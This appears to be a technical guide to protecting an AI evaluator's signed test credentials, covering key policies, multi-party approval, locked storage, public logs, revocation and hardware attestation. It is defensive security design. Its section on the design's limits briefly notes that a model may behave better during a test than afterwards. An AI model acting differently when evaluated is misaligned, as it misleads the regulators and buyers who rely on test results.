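| Role | People | What they may do | What they can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seven employees | Register test plans, run tests, save outputs | Write or approve a credential |
| Reviewer | Two employees from another team | Recompute the score and the hash, approve | Run tests or change the key policy |
| Oversight body | Three outside members and their engineer | Control the key policy, approval service, storage and monitor; the members also approve safety credentials | Change the key policy, unless two members log in together |
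| Log operator | A university | Add entries and issue proofs | Sign credentials or remove entries unnoticed |
| Witnesses | Five other organisations | Countersign the log's state | Read or change the credentials |

Microsoft's example of a signing application also starts by listing the separate groups who manage, deploy and audit it. The three employees missing from the table work in management and sales and need no access.

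Safety credentials and routine results have separate keys, and the list of accepted public keys gives each key's purpose. For a routine result, the reviewers' machine runs the checks and approves the credential automatically. A safety credential needs approval from one reviewer and one member of the oversight body.

If each key holder has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being absent, as guessed earlier, an attacker would have about a 1.4% chance of controlling an approver from each group. The evaluator could get both approvals on 98.9% of days. Accepting any two of the five approvers would raise the attacker's chance to 2.3% and let the evaluator's two reviewers approve a false safety credential without any outsider.

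The list of accepted keys also has to be signed, and relying parties' software accepts a new list only if at least three of five keyholders have signed it. The keyholders are two of the evaluator's employees and the three members of the oversight body, each with a key on a hardware token.

### One credential from plan to publication

Suppose a developer asks for a safety evaluation of an unreleased model:

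1. **Monday, 09:00.** The operator registers the hash of the test plan in the public log.
2. **Monday to Wednesday.** The test runs on machines that have no access to the approval service or the key. As the model produces its answers, a program copies them to locked storage in the oversight body's account.
3. **Thursday, 10:00.** The reviewers' machine runs the grading program on the stored answers, writes the credential and computes its hash.
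4. **Thursday, 11:00.** A reviewer checks the credential on a separate device, which recomputes the hash, and approves it with a hardware token.
5. **Thursday, 14:00.** A member of the oversight body does the same on a device with different software.
6. **Thursday, 14:05.** The approval service confirms that both approvals match the stored credential, that the plan was in the log before the test and that nobody has used the credential number before. It also runs the grading program again. It then sends a notice to the developer and all five approvers and waits 24 hours.
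7. **Friday, 14:05.** Nobody has objected, so the approval service requests the signature from KMS and records the hash, the approvals and the signature together.
8. **Friday, 14:06.** The university adds the credential to its log, and at least four of the five witnesses countersign the new state. The approval service attaches the proof of inclusion, and the evaluator publishes the credential.

The wait comes before the signature because a thief with a finished credential would use it immediately. Routine results skip the wait and the two human approvals, so they can appear within minutes of the test.

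Registering the plan in advance also makes it harder to hide a bad result. If the log contains a plan but no credential a month later, anyone can ask what happened to the evaluation. A developer may withdraw a model for good reasons, so the evaluator should log a short cancellation notice when this happens.

The locked storage should use compliance mode, the stronger of the two locks on Amazon's file storage. Under the weaker one, governance mode, people with a special permission can still delete locked files. Under compliance mode, no user can delete or overwrite them, not even the root user, according to AWS. KodeKloud, a training company, notes that the files still disappear if the customer deletes the entire AWS account, so the oversight body should keep a second copy with another provider.

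A three-year lock would cover a credential that lasts twelve months and two more years for investigations. The oversight body should try the setting on a small file first, because it can extend a lock in compliance mode but not shorten it. Entering 30 years instead of three by mistake would commit the evaluator to paying for the storage until the 2050s.

### Five attacks on the design

| Attack | Main control | Result |
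|---|---|---|
| A thief takes an operator's laptop | The key policy gives operators no right to sign | Stopped |
| An operator changes a score | The reviewers' machine recomputes it from the locked answers | Stopped |
| A false screen misleads both approvers | The approval service checks the stored credential itself | Stopped, unless the attacker also controls the approval service |
| The log operator deletes an entry | Witnesses refuse to countersign the shortened log | Revealed |
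| A dishonest cloud administrator obtains a signature | Relying parties reject unlogged credentials, and monitors find logged ones | Revealed, or stopped if a second provider must also sign |

A reviewer's laptop is a more valuable target than an operator's, particularly if the hardware token is plugged in. The thief would then have one of the two approvals required for a safety credential. Even if the thief obtained the second approval, the other four approvers would receive a notice during the 24-hour wait.

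The oversight body's engineer has the best opportunity to cheat, because they maintain the approval service and could install a version that signs anything. They also run the oversight body's monitor and could silence it. The evaluator should run its own monitor, which takes little work because the log is public and the evaluator has the test schedule. A reviewer should also approve every change to the approval service's code, although someone with full access to the account might bypass this rule.

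The two misled approvers are in the same position as Bybit's executives. The attacker has to get a false credential past two devices that run different software, and then past the approval service, which retrieves the credential from storage without relying on the approvers' screens. The developer is a useful extra check during the wait because it would notice a failing score that should have been a pass, but it would have less reason to report an error in its favour.

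Amazon's controls against its own staff are good but incomplete. Several people have to authorise each change to the software inside the KMS devices, and an independent group within Amazon reviews the process, which makes it hard to steal a key. But when a customer deletes the only user with access to a key, Amazon tells the customer to contact its support department to regain control. Some Amazon employees can evidently change who controls a key, and an impostor might persuade them to do so. The dedicated products are stricter. Google can't restore access for a customer who loses a quorum of administrator keys, and Microsoft states that its staff can't recover a Managed HSM without the customer's quorum.

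The cheaper solution is to require a second signature. The evaluator's reviewers create another key in Google's shared HSM service, under an account that the oversight body doesn't control, and relying parties accept a safety credential only if both signatures are valid. Amazon's staff and the oversight body's engineer can't use the Google key, and the reviewers can't use the Amazon key. This costs $2.50 a month, and the evaluator no longer depends on a single company whose AI models it may have to test.

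### What the design cannot catch

No step in this design detects a badly designed test. If the questions have leaked into the model's training data, or the grader accepts wrong answers, the reviewers will recompute the same misleading score. The design also does not help if a model behaves better during a test than afterwards, or if the developer supplies one model for testing and sells another under the same name.

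An operator could also rig the test itself, for example by giving the model the answers before the program starts saving its output. The reviewers could reduce this risk by rerunning a random tenth of the tests on their own machines. If an operator rigged five tests in a year, the reviewers would have about a 41% chance of rerunning at least one of them. For the ten safety evaluations a month, rerunning part of every test would be better.

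If an operator, a reviewer and a member of the oversight body collude, they can produce a false credential with genuine approvals, a valid signature and a log entry. The saved answers and the names of the approvers would help an investigator, but only if someone outside the group became suspicious.

### Revoking and reissuing credentials after a theft

Suppose a monitor finds a routine credential in the log that matches no evaluation. An intruder has stolen the approval service's login credential and used it to request signatures. The response could go like this:

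1. Whoever is on call disables the key. This stops new signatures but leaves existing ones valid, so the other steps are still necessary.
2. The oversight body cancels the stolen login and saves copies of the request record, the approval service's record and the log.
3. It compares all three with the evaluation schedule. Suppose the first unexplained signature is nine days old and there are two in total.
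4. The evaluator revokes the two false credentials and announces what happened.
5. The reviewers' machine recomputes the scores of the roughly 120 genuine credentials from those nine days, in case the intruder also altered some of them.
6. The oversight body creates a new key, and three of the five list holders sign a new list. The old key gets an end date, and credentials that were in the log before that date stay valid.

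With the old key file, the evaluator would have had no complete record to compare. If the key had been in use for three months, the evaluator would have had to question about 1,200 credentials.

The evaluator should keep the disabled key for a while instead of deleting it, because its console entry still shows when it was last used, which investigators may need to know. For the same reason, the oversight body should set an alarm for any request to delete a key. An Azure customer can also turn on purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently deleting a key for 7 to 90 days.

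If a genuine credential needs replacing, the evaluator issues a new one with a new number, the old credential's hash and the original test date. It doesn't have to repeat the test if it still has the locked answers. If the answers weren't saved, the evaluator should withdraw the credential or run the test again.

Relying parties learn about revocations from a status list, which the evaluator signs every day with a separate key. Their software should reject any list more than three days old, because an attacker might block newer lists to keep a revoked credential in use. However, an outage of more than three days at the evaluator would make every credential temporarily unusable. The evaluator can reduce this risk by letting several other organisations host copies of the list, which relying parties can verify by their signature.

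### Signing in an emergency

Most emergencies call for a revocation, which should be quick and easy, so one person on call can add a credential to the status list. A mistaken or malicious revocation could embarrass a developer and delay a sale, but the evaluator can reverse it the next morning.

Issuing a new credential in a hurry is more dangerous, because an attacker trying to avoid the checks will also claim urgency. The design therefore never reduces the number of approvers. If a regulator needs a safety result the same day, the approval service can skip the 24-hour wait and sign with a third key. The list of accepted keys limits that key to credentials that expire within seven days, so a forged credential issued this way would last a week at most. After the full wait, the evaluator replaces the temporary credential with an ordinary one.

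KMS can keep copies of the same key in several regions, so the approval service can switch to a second region during a cloud outage. Each copy costs another $1 a month and needs an equally strict policy, since an intruder will use whichever copy is easiest to reach.

Approvers are more likely to be unavailable than the cloud service. In March 2026, AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test approvals, which let customers check whether their approvers still respond. The evaluator could run a similar test every three months by signing a test credential for a nonexistent model. Google's single-tenant product forces a similar exercise, because a quorum of administrators must renew it at least every 120 days or it switches itself off and its keys stop working.

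### How outsiders can check that a key is in hardware

An evaluator can easily claim that it keeps its key in an HSM, and outsiders can't check this from its signatures. Some HSMs, such as the YubiHSM 2, can issue a key attestation, a signed statement about the key that gives outsiders some evidence.

Manufacturers use different formats for these statements, so a relying party currently needs a different checking program for each. Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*, propose a common format through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. A statement can have three kinds of content:

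| Part | Examples of content |
|---|---|
| Platform | Firmware version, whether the device is in its FIPS mode |
| Key | The public key, whether anyone can extract the private key |
| Transaction | A random number from the person who asked for the statement |

A relying party would check a statement in this order:

1. It sends the evaluator a fresh random number, and the evaluator passes it to the HSM.
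2. The HSM returns the signed statement with its certificates.
3. The relying party traces the certificates to the manufacturer's public key and verifies the signature.
4. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent and that the public key is the one on the evaluator's list.
5. It confirms that nobody can extract the private key and that the firmware has no known flaws.

The evaluator could publish one new statement a week, using the latest root hash of the public log as the random number, to avoid answering every buyer separately.

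The draft format by Fiset and colleagues doesn't set rules for which statements to accept, so the person who writes the checking program has to decide. A statement may have no signature, and the random number is optional, because some very simple devices carry a fixed statement from the factory. A carelessly written program could therefore accept an unsigned statement or an old one. The draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless the group renews it.

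The PKI Consortium, an industry group, lists key attestation as supported by Google's Cloud HSM, Azure Managed HSM and Yubico's devices, but not by AWS KMS, AWS CloudHSM or Azure Key Vault. It also notes that Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's dedicated HSM services all use Marvell hardware, which supports attestation, so Amazon could probably offer it too. In this design, outsiders can check the Google key that makes the second signature but have to trust Amazon about the other key.

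Attestation also doesn't show who may use the key. The oversight body should therefore publish the key policy, leaving out account names if necessary, and have an auditor confirm once a year that the published version is the one in force.

### The cost for a small body

A twelve-person evaluator might reasonably object that this design is too complex for an organisation its size. The cloud keys are inexpensive. Three Amazon keys for routine, safety and emergency credentials, a fourth for the status list and the Google key come to $6.50 a month, and 400 signatures cost less than a cent. Staff time costs much more. If two approvers each spend half an hour on a safety credential, ten credentials a month take ten hours. The approval service may take an engineer several weeks to write, and someone has to maintain it afterwards. A small team could also make mistakes in a complicated system that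 it would avoid in a simple one.

The evaluator doesn't have to do everything at once. This order puts the steps with the most protection for the least work first:

1. **Move the key.** The oversight body creates a new key in its own AWS account and allows the evaluator's signing server to use it. AWS confirms that a program can sign with a key from another account. This takes a few days and ends the risk of a copied file.
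2. **Save the evidence.** The evaluator sends the request record, the raw answers and every credential to locked storage.
3. **Use a public log.** The evaluator records each credential's hash in an existing log, such as Sigstore's, and starts a monitor. It also logs all its old credentials that match an evaluation, then ends the old key's validity for anything else.
4. **Separate the machines.** The tests run on one machine, and another recomputes the scores and requests the signatures.
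5. **Add the approval service.** It begins with safety credentials, which are few and matter most.
6. **Add the second signature** from another provider, with its proof of hardware.

An evaluator that stopped after step 3 would still have a key that a thief can't copy and a record that outsiders can check. That is probably enough for routine benchmark results, but not for safety evaluations that a regulator relies on, because one employee with access to the signing server could still issue a false result, and the monitor would detect it only afterwards.

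The relying parties' software should support all six steps from the start. The evaluator can add an approver or a key in an afternoon, but it may take years for every buyer to update the software. The first version should therefore read each key's purpose from the signed list, count the required signatures and check for a log entry, even while the list still requires only one signature.
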